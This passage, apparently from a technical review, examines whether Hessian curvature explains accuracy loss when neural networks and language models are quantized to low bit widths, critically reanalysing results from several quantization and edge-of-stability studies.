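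Rounding to nearest left OPT-125m inside the bowl in the loss around its trained weights at 8 and 6 bits, near the bowl's edge at 4 bits, and outside it at 3 and 2 bits. GPTQ moved the weights further than rounding to nearest did, but in a direction where the loss rose less steeply. This worked well at 8 and 6 bits. At 4 bits and below, the loss was still high, because a gentle slope near the trained weights did not predict the loss further out.

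Xu and colleagues also compared GPTQ with a short run of QAT on 11 models, using the same 128 pieces of text for both. QAT nearly always gave a lower loss, and the gap was largest at low precision. In some cases GPTQ did worse than rounding to nearest, even though it had reduced the error in each layer's output, as designed.

Xu and colleagues also differ from Li, Ma and Cui on where QAT ends up. Along straight lines from OPT-125m's trained weights to quantized weights outside the bowl, the loss rose to a ridge and then fell. Xu and colleagues conclude that QAT had found a separate basin, whereas Li, Ma and Cui describe a return to the original one. Both could be right, because the ridges appeared at very low precision, while Li, Ma and Cui's Llama-style model used a 4-bit format.

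Xu and colleagues used a single step size for each weight matrix, which is coarser than current practice. A separate step size for each channel or small group of weights usually makes the rounding error smaller, so a 4-bit model might stay well inside the bowl.

### Curvature in the step size

Some papers report that the loss landscape gets steeper at low precision but measure curvature with respect to something other than the weights. An early example is *Loss Aware Post-training Quantization* (Nahshan, Chmiel and colleagues, 2019), which computed the Hessian of a quantized network's loss with respect to its step sizes, holding the trained weights fixed.

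They summarized this Hessian by its Gaussian curvature, which is its determinant divided by (1 + ‖g‖²)², where g is the gradient with respect to the step sizes. The curvature was 6.7 × 10⁻²⁵ at 4 bits and 0.58 at 2 bits. The ratio is enormous partly because a determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues. In a network with 40 step sizes, for example, a fourfold increase in every eigenvalue would be enough to produce it.

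Nahshan and colleagues tried five ways of choosing the step sizes for ResNet-50, which differed in how heavily they penalized large errors. The choice hardly mattered at 4 bits, but it changed accuracy by more than 20 points at 2 bits.

Their method, designed around this finding, first chooses each layer's step size separately under several error measures, then fits a parabola to the network's loss to find the best of these measures, and then adjusts all the step sizes together. With 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), ResNet-50 reached 70.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 36.4% when each layer's step size minimized squared error and 76.1% at full precision.

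von Berg, Datres and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization*, studied the same kind of sensitivity in language models, but used the error in a layer's output instead of the network's loss. They proved that for a wide layer with random Gaussian weights and sufficiently varied inputs, this error has a single best step size. Then they calculated how sharply the error rises when the step size is off by a given percentage. This curvature falls roughly exponentially as bits are added. Their formula gives about 1.0 at 2 bits and 0.46 at 3 bits.

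Tests of five rules for setting the step size, using GPTQ on five language models, followed the same trend. For Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, perplexity on WikiText-2 ranged from 11.8, with a rule that von Berg and colleagues devised, to 41.5, with the common rule of making the grid just wide enough for the largest weight. At 6 bits or more, the choice of rule made almost no difference in any of the models.

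Neither result implies that a network's weights are in a sharper minimum at low precision. In von Berg and colleagues' theory, a layer's output error is a fixed quadratic function of the rounding error, so the Hessian of the output error with respect to the weights is the same at every bit width. Even so, the curvature with respect to the step size more than doubles when precision drops from 3 bits to 2.

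### How far the quadratic picture holds

Defenders of the Hessian can reply that at 8 bits, and often at 4, rounding moves the weights so little that the quadratic approximation is still accurate. The results from OPT-125m support this at 8 and 6 bits. The lack of any advantage for QAT in the two ResNets at 4 bits also supports it, but less directly.

*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that seems to contradict this reply. Hu and colleagues rounded the language model Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits and compared the actual rise in loss with the Taylor expansion's prediction. The gradient term was 0.00089 and the second-order term −0.00006, but the loss rose by 0.100, more than 100 times their sum. They argue that rounding so many weights adds up to a long move, which ends outside the small region where the expansion is valid.

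However, they only estimated the Hessian, by averaging the product of each sample's gradient with itself and putting a minus sign in front. The minus sign means the second-order term can never be positive, although the curvature along a rounding error should usually be positive near a minimum. Even without the minus sign, the term would be over 1,000 times too small. This may be because they averaged gradients over the words of a passage before multiplying them, which can shrink the estimate by a factor of up to roughly the number of words.

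Their own measurements allow a better test. They also moved the weights only part of the way towards their rounded values and recorded the loss. If the loss is quadratic, then subtracting the gradient term and dividing by the square of the fraction moved should always give the same number:

| Fraction of the move | Gradient term | Actual rise in loss | Remainder ÷ fraction² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00000446 | 0.00000668 | 0.089 |
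| 0.01 | 0.00000892 | 0.0000181 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000446 | 0.000273 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000892 | 0.00100 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.000892 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The last column is nearly constant. (An even smaller move, of 0.001, gives 0.062, but the loss rises so little there that numerical precision probably limits the result.) A quadratic fitted to the first tenth of the move predicts a total rise of about 0.092, 8% too low. The loss was therefore close to quadratic all the way to the 4-bit weights, with no sign of a flat region or a sudden steep rise, so the error came from the estimate of the Hessian.

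Hu and colleagues also rounded the model's 16 layers one at a time. The separate rises in loss added up to 0.093, compared with 0.100 when all the layers were rounded together. They stress this difference, but it means that interactions between layers accounted for only about 7% of the total rise.

The test covers one small model with a favourable 4-bit quantizer, SqueezeLLM, which places its allowed values where the weights cluster. A coarser grid at the same number of bits could move the weights much further from their original values, as it may have done in OPT-125m. The test also supports the quadratic term for the actual rounding error, δᵀHδ, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that λmax determines the loss.

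At 2 or 3 bits, measuring the loss or its gradient away from the original weights is safer. *SignRoundV2* (2025), a method for quantizing language models to very low precision, argues that second-order measures give only a relative trend, not a reliable estimate of the true loss. It instead multiplies the rounding error by the gradient at the quantized weights. In the basin with r = 0.1 and μ = 1,000, moving y from 0 to 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.3 × 200 = 60, three times the true rise of 20. For a simple parabola, the estimate is twice the true rise. This method isn't accurate either, but its estimate does include the wall's effect.

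Hu and colleagues average the gradient over many points on the path from the original weights to the rounded ones. With 32 intervals, their estimate of the rise in loss for Llama 3.2 1B was 0.1026, and the actual rise on the same data was 0.1024. But computing the estimate requires the rounded weights, so it can't predict how well a network will quantize before anyone has tried.

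## Whether curvature rises or falls as bits are removed

The λmax bound and the trace formula both treat curvature as fixed while bits are removed. That is correct for the original weights in PTQ, because the Hessian there doesn't depend on how the weights are later rounded. But rounding changes the weights, and QAT also moves the latent weights, so the curvature at the rounded or latent weights could depend on the number of bits. Researchers have reported both sharper and flatter networks at low precision.

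### Reports of a sharper loss

In *Bit-shrinking*, Lin, Peng and colleagues (2023) plotted the loss around ResNet-20 image classifiers for CIFAR-100 at full precision and at several lower precisions. Each plot shows the loss as a height as the weights move by varying amounts along two random directions. The surface was more ragged at lower precision, and Lin and colleagues concluded that low-bit networks easily get trapped in bad minima.

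A jagged plot doesn't necessarily mean high curvature, though. If rounding stays on while the weights move, the loss changes only when a weight crosses a rounding threshold. On a grid from −1 to 0.875, moving one weight from −0.5 to 0.5 crosses about 136 thresholds at 8 bits but only one at 2 bits, where the single jump is much larger. The 2-bit plot can therefore look jagged and the 8-bit plot smooth even if the underlying smooth loss is identical. Random directions also tend to miss the steepest ones, so the plots provide little information about λmax.

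Lin and colleagues computed no eigenvalues, so their results aren't evidence about λmax. Their "sharpness" term is the rise in loss that rounding causes. Even with a fixed Hessian, this term would grow about 25-fold from 4 bits to 2 if the errors were in random directions, because the squared error grows by that much. Their method keeps the term small by lowering the bit width in fractional steps and adjusting the weights after each one. It worked well with 2-bit weights and activations (W2A2), where ResNet18 reached 57.33% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 45.27% when they went straight to 2 bits.

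In *BD-Net*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained versions of MobileNet V1, a compact image classifier, with 1-bit weights and activations, and plotted the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues of each. A plain binarized version had a notably higher top eigenvalue than the full-precision network.

Their explanation depends as much on the architecture as on the number of bits. MobileNet V1 relies on depth-wise convolutions, in which each output channel depends on a single input channel. Such a channel's output may hardly vary, and batch normalization then divides it by its very small standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.01, normalization magnifies the effect of a small change in the weights 100 times. A loss that is quadratic in the output becomes 10,000 times as curved with respect to those weights.

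Kim and colleagues made two changes to counter this. They added each depth-wise layer's input to its output before normalization, and they ran two binary convolutions in parallel with different thresholds, which gives three output levels instead of two. Together, these brought the top eigenvalue close to that of the full-precision network and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.94% to 58.28%. ReActNet, an earlier binary network that uses ordinary convolutions, also had similar eigenvalues. The added sharpness was therefore specific to one way of binarizing one architecture rather than general to 1-bit networks.

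### A language model that gets flatter

The most detailed evidence that curvature falls comes from *WinQ*, in which Li, Liu and colleagues estimated Hessian spectra during QAT of a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows the largest absolute eigenvalue after 80,000 steps at the latent weights, at the quantized weights, and at the point 40% of the way from the latent to the quantized weights. The last column shows perplexity on WikiText-2 after full training with ParetoQ, the QAT method they built on. The original model's perplexity was 9.6.

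| Weight bits | Latent weights | 40% of the way | Quantized weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.13 | 8.06 | 7.12 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 6.24 | 7.70 | 6.38 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 3.09 | 2.05 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.72 | 1.13 | 16.9 |

Curvature falls with each bit removed, at all three points. The share of eigenvalues near zero rises from 41% at 3 bits to 55% at 2 bits and 63% at 1 bit. Rounding the activations has a similar effect. With 1-bit weights, the spectrum has 23% more small eigenvalues at 8-bit activations than at 16-bit, and 32% more at 4-bit.

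By far the largest drop in the table is between 3 bits and 2, but the quantizer also changes there. Li, Liu and colleagues used LSQ at 3 and 4 bits, another quantizer at 2 bits and a third at 1 bit. In their main experiments, the learning rate was also twice as high at 1 and 2 bits as at 3 and 4 bits. However, they saw the same pattern in a 30-million-parameter model trained from scratch with other QAT methods, where the largest eigenvalue was about 15 at 3 bits and 3 at 1 bit.

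Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights at these low-curvature points had stalled near saddle points, not in flat minima. The gradient was small, between 0.1% and 1% of the length of the weight vector, but the spectrum had both positive and negative eigenvalues. The negative eigenvalues also complicate the comparison, because the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value may be one of them. λmax is at most 0.93 at 1 bit, but at 3 bits it could be well below 6.24.

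The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, does not have this problem. Li, Liu and colleagues left it at full precision, and its eigenvalues were never negative. Its top eigenvalue and trace both fell as they used fewer bits for the rest of the network.

### Speeding up training by raising curvature

Li, Liu and colleagues treat low curvature as a problem to correct. Plain gradient descent escapes a saddle point at a rate that depends on the negative curvature there. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of −1, each step increases the distance from the saddle by 1%, so the distance grows tenfold in about 230 steps. With a curvature of −0.1, this takes about 2,300 steps.

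Their method, WinQ, makes two changes to QAT. A few times during training, it resets the latent weights W part of the way towards their quantized values:

W ← (1 − α)W + αQ(W)

In the earlier example, where a latent weight of 0.30 rounds to 0.25, a reset with α = 0.4 moves the latent weight to 0.28. The other change adds a little Gaussian noise to the latent weights at every step before rounding, an idea from earlier work on escaping saddle points.

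In the 2-bit model, moving 40% of the way to the quantized weights raised the largest absolute eigenvalue by 88%, from 1.64 to 3.09. (Li, Liu and colleagues give 84% in their text.) In tests with 1- to 2-bit weights, WinQ reached ParetoQ's training loss in 1.5 to 4 times fewer steps. It lowered the final perplexity from 16.9 to 15.3 at 1 bit and from 12.5 to 11.9 at 2 bits. At 3 and 4 bits, there was almost no difference.

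Both changes contributed at 1 bit, where perplexity was 16.5 without the resets and 16.0 without the noise. But there are several reasons to doubt that higher curvature caused the improvement:

- **The reset doesn't change the quantized network.** If the grid stays fixed, 0.28 still rounds to 0.25. QAT computes its gradient at the quantized weights, so the next gradient for the weights is essentially the same as it would have been without the reset. The curvature at the latent weights has changed, but QAT doesn't compute the loss there.
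- **The optimizer was AdamW.** It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue too, but it barely changes AdamW's path. Small eigenvalues alone therefore don't make it slow.
- **More curvature didn't always bring better results.** In the 2-bit model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 raised the largest absolute eigenvalue at the latent weights to 3.53, the highest of the levels tested. In the 1-bit model, the same noise gave a perplexity of 16.3, worse than no noise.

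The theory in *WinQ* doesn't establish whether curvature rises or falls as bits are removed. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a reset is equivalent to a step on the penalty (γ/2)‖W − Q(W)‖², which adds γ to every eigenvalue of the penalized objective. Adding γ can reduce the magnitude of a negative eigenvalue, which flattens a direction that leads away from a saddle. For example, if the eigenvalues are 3 and −5 and γ = 1, they become 4 and −4, so the largest absolute value falls from 5 to 4.

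Another possible explanation is that resets stop weights from flipping between grid values. The latent weight of 0.30 was 0.0125 from the threshold at 0.3125. At 0.28, it is 0.0325 away, so a small update or noise is less likely to push it across.

Even so, WinQ's results fit poorly with the idea that QAT works better when it finds flatter weights. The 2-bit models trained with noise had largest Hessian eigenvalues of 3.2 to 3.5 at their quantized weights, compared with 2.05 without noise, even though noise of a suitable size improved performance.

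### Two scientific models

Baldi, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Analysis for Reliable Quantized ML Models for Scientific Sensing*, tested a wider range of precisions on two much smaller networks. One is an encoder with 2,288 parameters that compresses detector data at the Large Hadron Collider. The other uses camera images to estimate the strength of a plasma instability in a fusion device. They trained both networks with QAT at 3 to 12 bits, with and without two kinds of regularization, and repeated each training run three times.

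From 5 bits up, the Hessian trace increased with bit width in both networks, the same direction as in *WinQ*. Baldi and colleagues also plotted the loss along the top eigenvector. The 4-bit encoder had a wider and flatter basin than the 8- and 12-bit versions, but the loss at the bottom of the basin was higher.

The fusion model looked quite different. Its low-precision version had a minimum about as low as the others, but the slice was sharper and more jagged. This suggests that the fusion model gets sharper at low precision, whereas the trace plot suggests that it gets flatter.

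Both plots can be right. The trend in the trace holds only from 5 bits up, and the sharp slice may come from a lower precision. The trace can also fall while the top eigenvalue, which shapes the slice, rises. Suppose a low-bit network has one eigenvalue of 10 and 1,000 of 0.001, and a high-bit network has one of 5 and 1,000 of 0.02. The low-bit network has the higher top eigenvalue but the lower trace, 11 against 25. A slice also extends well beyond the point where the Hessian is computed, and rounding adds jumps to the loss. Baldi and colleagues found a jagged shape at low precision even along a random direction in which the fusion model's loss barely changed.

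Their interpretation of the fusion model is also inconsistent. They treat a low trace as a sign of robustness and report a higher trace at high precision, which would imply that the model is less robust there. But flipping its most sensitive bits did less damage at high precision, and they describe this result as consistent with the trace.

An earlier study of the encoder, *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (Baldi, Campos and colleagues, 2024), found no steady trend in its landscape plots. The loss surface was very jagged at 2 bits, fairly smooth at 4 and 6 bits, and sharp and narrow at 8 bits. According to the paper's text, a heat map in the same study shows lower curvature at lower bit widths. The text describes the plotted quantity as the Hessian trace, but the caption describes it as the logarithm of the top eigenvalue, and the example above shows why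 this difference matters.

### Rounding as a source of noise

A theoretical argument in *HLHLp* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2020) suggests that QAT should find flatter weights at low precision. QAT uses the gradient at the quantized weights. Near a minimum w\*, this gradient is roughly H(w + δ − w\*), so the rounding error δ adds Hδ to the ordinary gradient. If δ behaves like random noise, this extra term is largest in the directions of highest curvature. In a direction with curvature λ, it raises the average loss in proportion to λ² times the learning rate times the squared quantization step size. Low precision and a high learning rate should therefore drive the weights out of sharp minima more readily than flat ones.

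Shin and colleagues built a training schedule on this idea. They trained at full precision, retrained at 2 bits with a high learning rate to leave sharp regions, retrained at 8 bits with a low rate, and finished at 2 bits. On CIFAR-100, a 2-bit ResNet-20 reached 66.44% accuracy, compared with 64.47% after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.01% at full precision. The theory predicts this gain, but the extra retraining could also have contributed to it, since the schedule has three retraining stages instead of one.

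In *QGen*, AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar prediction by treating rounding as a penalty. For a network with output f and a squared-error loss, a rounding error δ changes the output by about δᵀ∇f. If the errors are random with mean zero, the expected loss of the quantized network is the original loss plus the average of (δᵀ∇f)². When the errors are also independent and the network fits its data closely, the added term is the expected rise in loss given by the trace formula. Minimizing the quantized network's loss then also penalizes a large trace, and the penalty grows stronger with each bit removed.

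Both arguments assume that the rounding error is random, but the same weights always give the same error. QAT can adapt to that error by adjusting other weights, without making the loss flatter in general.

AskariHemmat and colleagues tested their prediction on image classifiers trained with QAT. They used two measures of sharpness: one adds random noise to the weights, and the other searches for the most damaging change. They calculated both in a plain version and in a version that takes the size of the weights into account. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, one of the measures gave these results, where higher means sharper:

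| Precision | Length of weight vector | Plain measure | Scaled measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 379 | 7.9 | 22.2 |
| 8 bits | 213 | 20.4 | 17.6 |
| 4 bits | 213 | 35.0 | 17.8 |
| 2 bits | 214 | 245.7 | 18.0 |

For one network tested by AskariHemmat and colleagues, a plain measure of sharpness makes the quantized versions look much sharper than the original, but scaling it by the size of the weights makes them look flatter. A second measure shows the same disagreement between its plain and scaled forms. Across all the networks they tested, the plain measures gave mixed results, while the scaled ones mostly showed the quantized versions to be flatter. They suspect that researchers who believed quantization sharpens the loss, including Liu, Cai and Zhuang in *Sharpness-Aware Quantization*, had not accounted for the size of the weights.

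Differences in weight size can make curvature comparisons misleading. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the weight vector had a norm of 415 at full precision and 78 at 2 bits. If the two networks computed the same function and differed only in scale, the one with smaller weights would have 28 times the curvature.

But overall scale can't explain everything in the table for ResNet-50. The weight vector has almost the same length at 8, 4 and 2 bits, yet the plain measure grows 12-fold from 8 bits to 2. The scaled measure rises only slightly over that range. It falls only between full precision and 8 bits, where rounding moves the weights least.

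That pattern suggests something other than rounding separates the full-precision networks from the rest. In ResNet-18, the weight vector at 8 bits was a fifth as long as at full precision, which 8-bit rounding alone could hardly cause. The 8-bit network was also more accurate, at 73.32% against 71.49%. Differences in training more likely caused both. The scaled results are therefore weak evidence that removing bits flattens the loss.

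### Comparing the measurements

| Source | Networks | Measure | Where measured | Effect of fewer bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-20 | Plots along random directions | Around each network | More ragged |
| Kim and colleagues | MobileNet V1, trained at 1 bit | Ten largest eigenvalues | Not stated | Higher λmax, unless the architecture changes |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 1B Llama after 80,000 steps of QAT | Largest absolute eigenvalue | Latent and quantized weights, and between | Lower |
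| Baldi and colleagues (2025) | Encoder and fusion model after QAT | Trace | End of training | Lower, down to 5 bits |
| Baldi and colleagues (2025) | The same two models | Slices along the top eigenvector | Around each network | Flatter encoder, sharper fusion model |
| AskariHemmat and colleagues | Image classifiers after QAT | Tolerance of weight changes | Trained weights | Mixed, or mostly flatter than full precision when scaled |

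The choice between post-training quantization (PTQ) and quantization-aware training (QAT) might explain why Lin and colleagues' plots, which appear in a paper on PTQ, differ from the results for the Llama model. It can't explain why the Llama model differs from the binarized MobileNet, because both were trained with rounding on. PTQ could also either raise or lower curvature. Rounding raises it when it moves the weights out of Li, Ma and Cui's flat basin, but would lower it if it moved them from Xu and colleagues' bowl onto the plateau.

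Whether the Hessian is computed at the latent or the quantized weights makes little difference in the Llama model, where the order of the bit widths is the same in both cases. The choice could still matter for the MobileNet, since Kim and colleagues don't specify which Hessian they used.

Flatness around a saddle point may only mean that training has stalled. Li, Liu and colleagues took the measurements in the table a third of the way through a 240,000-step run, so the measurements don't show how sharp the low-bit models would be if they ever reached a minimum.

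A change in weight scale could explain the whole fall in the Llama model's curvature from 4 bits to 1 only if the weight vector were about 2.8 times as long at 1 bit. That would be a large change for models that started from the same pretrained weights, but Li, Liu and colleagues don't report the vectors' lengths.

Length of training may matter most. In the 30-million-parameter model at 1 bit, the largest eigenvalue fell 60-fold, from about 180 after 1,000 steps to 3 after 10,000, while the difference between 3 bits and 1 was only fivefold. Comparing two precisions at different stages of training could therefore make either one appear to have the larger eigenvalue. The quantized Llama model was trained for another 80,000 steps, but the original pretrained network it was compared with was not, so some of the flattening relative to full precision could come from the extra training.

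These results don't support a general law relating precision to curvature. Precision can't determine curvature by itself if two 1-bit versions of MobileNet V1 have very different top eigenvalues. There is reasonable support for the narrower claim that small Llama-style models have lower curvature at fewer bits after the same number of QAT steps. Testing a broader claim properly would require training one architecture at each precision, plus a full-precision control, with the same starting weights, training duration and type of quantizer. The test should report the signed λmax and the norm of the weight vector.

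The Llama results rule out the simple version of the sharp-minimum explanation, in which low-bit networks do worse because training leaves them in regions of higher curvature. The 1-bit model had the lowest curvature and the worst perplexity. This does not by itself contradict the λmax bound, which depends on curvature times squared rounding error. The norm of the rounding error grew from 16% of the norm of the weights at 4 bits to 70% at 1 bit, so its square grew about 19-fold if the weights have the same norm in both models. The largest eigenvalue fell by a factor of 7.7, so the product still rose about 2.5-fold. But the bound assumes that the latent weights are at a minimum, which these were not, and the rise in the product comes entirely from the larger rounding error.

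## Whether a full-precision model's curvature predicts its loss after rounding

If curvature explains the accuracy loss from post-training quantization, then among full-precision networks rounded to the same grid, those with higher curvature should lose more accuracy. Checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, are a good way to test this because they share an architecture and a task, but their curvature can change a lot as training proceeds, especially when the learning rate changes.

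### The stability limit

Gradient descent changes the weights by the gradient times the learning rate, η, in the downhill direction. On the parabola ½λx² the gradient is λx, so one step takes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If λ is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, and x converges to the minimum. If λ is above 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so x still converges, while a curvature of 210 gives −1.1, and x grows tenfold in about 24 steps.

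A quadratic loss follows a separate parabola along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent with learning rate η can therefore settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue, λmax, is below 2/η. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit, so some minima that were too sharp become stable.

In practice, training tends to move into sharper regions, although the limit doesn't imply that it will. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with gradient descent on the full dataset at every step. λmax rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. In one run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and λmax immediately started to climb, levelling off at the new limit of 300. When they trained a VGG classifier with steps so small that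 the limit never applied, λmax rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

When a network learns from small random batches of data, as most do, λmax doesn't settle at a fixed value. Larger learning rates and smaller batches still keep it lower, according to earlier work that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues review.

### What Adam changes

Language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's step by p, a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. On the parabola, ignoring momentum, the factor becomes 1 − ηλ/p, so the limit applies to λ/p instead of λ. With many weights, the limit applies to the top eigenvalue of the "preconditioned" Hessian, which rescales the curvature by these divisors.

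Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that this eigenvalue, λ/p, levels off at 38/η under full-batch Adam with the usual momentum setting of 0.9. Without momentum, the limit would be 2/η. With η = 0.001, λ/p can reach 38,000, so if p is 0.001, λ can reach 38. If the gradients then grow and p doubles, λ can reach 76. The ordinary λmax can therefore keep rising while the learning rate stays constant, and in their experiments it usually did. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the same account.

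Lowering Adam's learning rate raises the limit on preconditioned curvature, which allows sharper solutions, but networks vary in how quickly they become sharper. In tests on small networks, *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that runs already at the limit before the learning rate decayed were at the new, higher limit afterwards. One run that hadn't yet reached the limit fell well behind as the limit rose, and caught up only slowly.

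Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, caution that there is no definitive proof that language models follow this pattern. Language models are trained with adaptive optimizers and random batches, typically on each piece of text only once. For these models, the link between learning rate and curvature has to be measured.

### Quantization error during training

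Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used GPTQ to round hundreds of checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits and measured quantization error as the percentage rise in cross-entropy loss. The checkpoints came from six open language-model projects, and the models had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens.

The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its developers kept the learning rate at 0.0002 for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. The 4-bit error rose quickly at the start, then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens. When the learning rate fell, the error rose far above any earlier value, even though the full-precision loss was improving.

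In the OLMo 2 models, the learning rate fell slowly along a cosine curve and then steeply in a short final phase. The error rose slowly during the first phase and sharply during the second. Apertus had large, fluctuating errors from the beginning, and Amber's 4-bit error jumped after a brief disturbance in its training, but in both models the error still increased as the learning rate decayed.

Developers often change the training data and the learning rate together, as OLMo 2's developers did. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained their own 160-million-parameter models on a single dataset. They held the learning rate at 0.003 and began decaying it at different points, producing models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens. The quantization error rose sharply during every decay and ended at a similar level each time, despite the tenfold difference in data. Two other quantization methods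 showed the same trend.

Higher peak learning rates also gave lower quantization error. In one comparison, rates of 0.001 and 0.003 led to similar full-precision losses, but the model trained at 0.003 did better after rounding. An OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, followed the same pattern.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar effect in models with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens. The damage from 4-bit rounding kept falling as the peak learning rate rose to 0.003, ten times the rate that gave the best unrounded model. Rounding also did less damage when the learning rate decayed over 10% of training instead of 20%, although 20% gave a better unrounded model.

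### Which eigenvalues follow the error

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked λmax, the trace and the 25 largest eigenvalues during training of the 160-million-parameter model. λmax surged whenever the learning rate decayed. The trace also rose abruptly, because the other eigenvalues were growing.

At a constant learning rate, the top eigenvalue rose for a while early on, but the other eigenvalues stayed low, the trace was stable, and the quantization error increased only slightly. The trace followed the error more closely than the top eigenvalue did. The formula for independent rounding errors predicts this, since one large eigenvalue contributes little to a sum of 160 million eigenvalues.

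Computing Hessian eigenvalues is too expensive for larger models, so Rofin and colleagues added random noise to the weights of five language models and measured how much the predictions changed. For small noise, the average change depends on curvature in all directions, which makes this test closer to the trace than to λmax. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, sensitivity to noise was flat while the learning rate was constant and increased dramatically when it fell. SmolLM3's quantization error jumped during the same decay. (Another inexpensive measure, introduced in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), detected rising curvature in a model with 7 billion parameters.)

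In the runs with different peak learning rates, rounding moved the weights further in models trained at higher rates but raised the loss less. Lower curvature would explain this, and both λmax and the trace were lower at higher learning rates.

A difference in weight scale alone couldn't produce this result, because the larger rounding error and the lower curvature would cancel out, as in the earlier example of a rescaled layer. Rounding did less damage to the models trained at higher learning rates, so they must have been flatter in a way that matters for rounding, or had rounding errors that pointed in less harmful directions.

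### A collapse at 4 bits but not at 8

In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) disputes that flatness protects a model from rounding. He measured all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a language model trained on 300 billion tokens with a cosine schedule. He used plain rounding to the nearest grid value instead of GPTQ, because GPTQ would repair some of the damage he wanted to measure.

The table gives perplexity at full precision and its percentage increase after rounding. The last column gives the rise in loss at 4 bits divided by the rise at 8 bits, both calculated from the perplexity increases.

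| Training step | Learning rate (% of peak) | Full-precision perplexity | 4-bit gap | 8-bit gap | Ratio of rises in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.2 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.04% | 165 |
| 30,000 | 91.3 | 35.7 | 9.1% | 0.04% | 218 |
| 70,000 | 57.2 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% | 98 |
| 83,000 | 44.3 | 34.4 | 19.1% | 0.11% | 159 |
| 100,000 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% | 193 |
| 120,000 | 15.7 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% | 170 |
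| 143,000 | 10.0 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% | 231 |

From step 70,000 to the end of training, the 4-bit gap grew from 11% to 517%, while full-precision perplexity barely changed and the 8-bit gap stayed below 1%. Armstrong writes that a model can collapse this way even when its λmax is about zero. But he reports no Hessian measurement for any checkpoint, so the claim is unsupported. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured λmax in a model of the same design and found that it rose when the learning rate decayed.

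He also argues that the 8-bit results rule out a general change in the weights and point to the coarseness of the 4-bit grid. This inference is doubtful because perplexity is exponential in the loss, which exaggerates the contrast. The final gaps in loss are about 1.82 at 4 bits and 0.0079 at 8 bits, a ratio of 231. If the two grids covered the same range, the 4-bit steps would be about 17 times as wide and the squared rounding error about 287 times as large. A quadratic loss with one fixed Hessian could therefore produce both a collapse at 4 bits and an almost invisible change at 8 bits.

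That calculation is rough because the grids group the weights differently. At 4 bits, each group of 128 weights has its own range, while at 8 bits a whole row shares one. The wider range makes the 8-bit steps relatively larger, which lowers the expected ratio. For normally distributed weights in rows of 768, the most common length in this model, the expected ratio would be about 170. Some of the ratios in the table are above that and others are below it.

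Between training step 70,000 and the end, the increase in loss from rounding grew sevenfold at 8 bits and 17-fold at 4 bits. If the loss had been perfectly quadratic and the ratio between the two quantization step sizes had stayed constant, both increases would have grown by the same factor. Part of the difference may be because the loss steepened beyond the range where the quadratic approximation works.

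Another part may come from outlying weights. Armstrong tracked the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few are much larger than the rest. It peaked at 27.9 around step 87,000 and then fell to 3.3, so outliers became less extreme during the collapse. He reasonably concludes that growing outliers didn't cause the collapse. But this change would also narrow the range of weights in a whole row more than in a typical small group, which would favour the 8-bit grid.

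Armstrong's own explanation is that late training moves many weights to positions between the 4-bit grid values. This can't fully explain a 17-fold rise in damage, because even if every weight sat exactly halfway between grid values, the average squared error would be only three times that of evenly spread weights. The rest must come from wider grid steps, a steeper loss, or errors that line up better with steep directions, and Armstrong's measurements don't separate these.

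The timing doesn't rule out the learning rate. Armstrong notes that the rate was still at 45% of its peak when the 4-bit gap began to grow rapidly, soon after full-precision perplexity had stopped improving. But the limit 2/η rises faster as η approaches zero. It increased only 1.7-fold as the rate fell to 57% of its peak, then another 5.7-fold as the rate fell to 10%.

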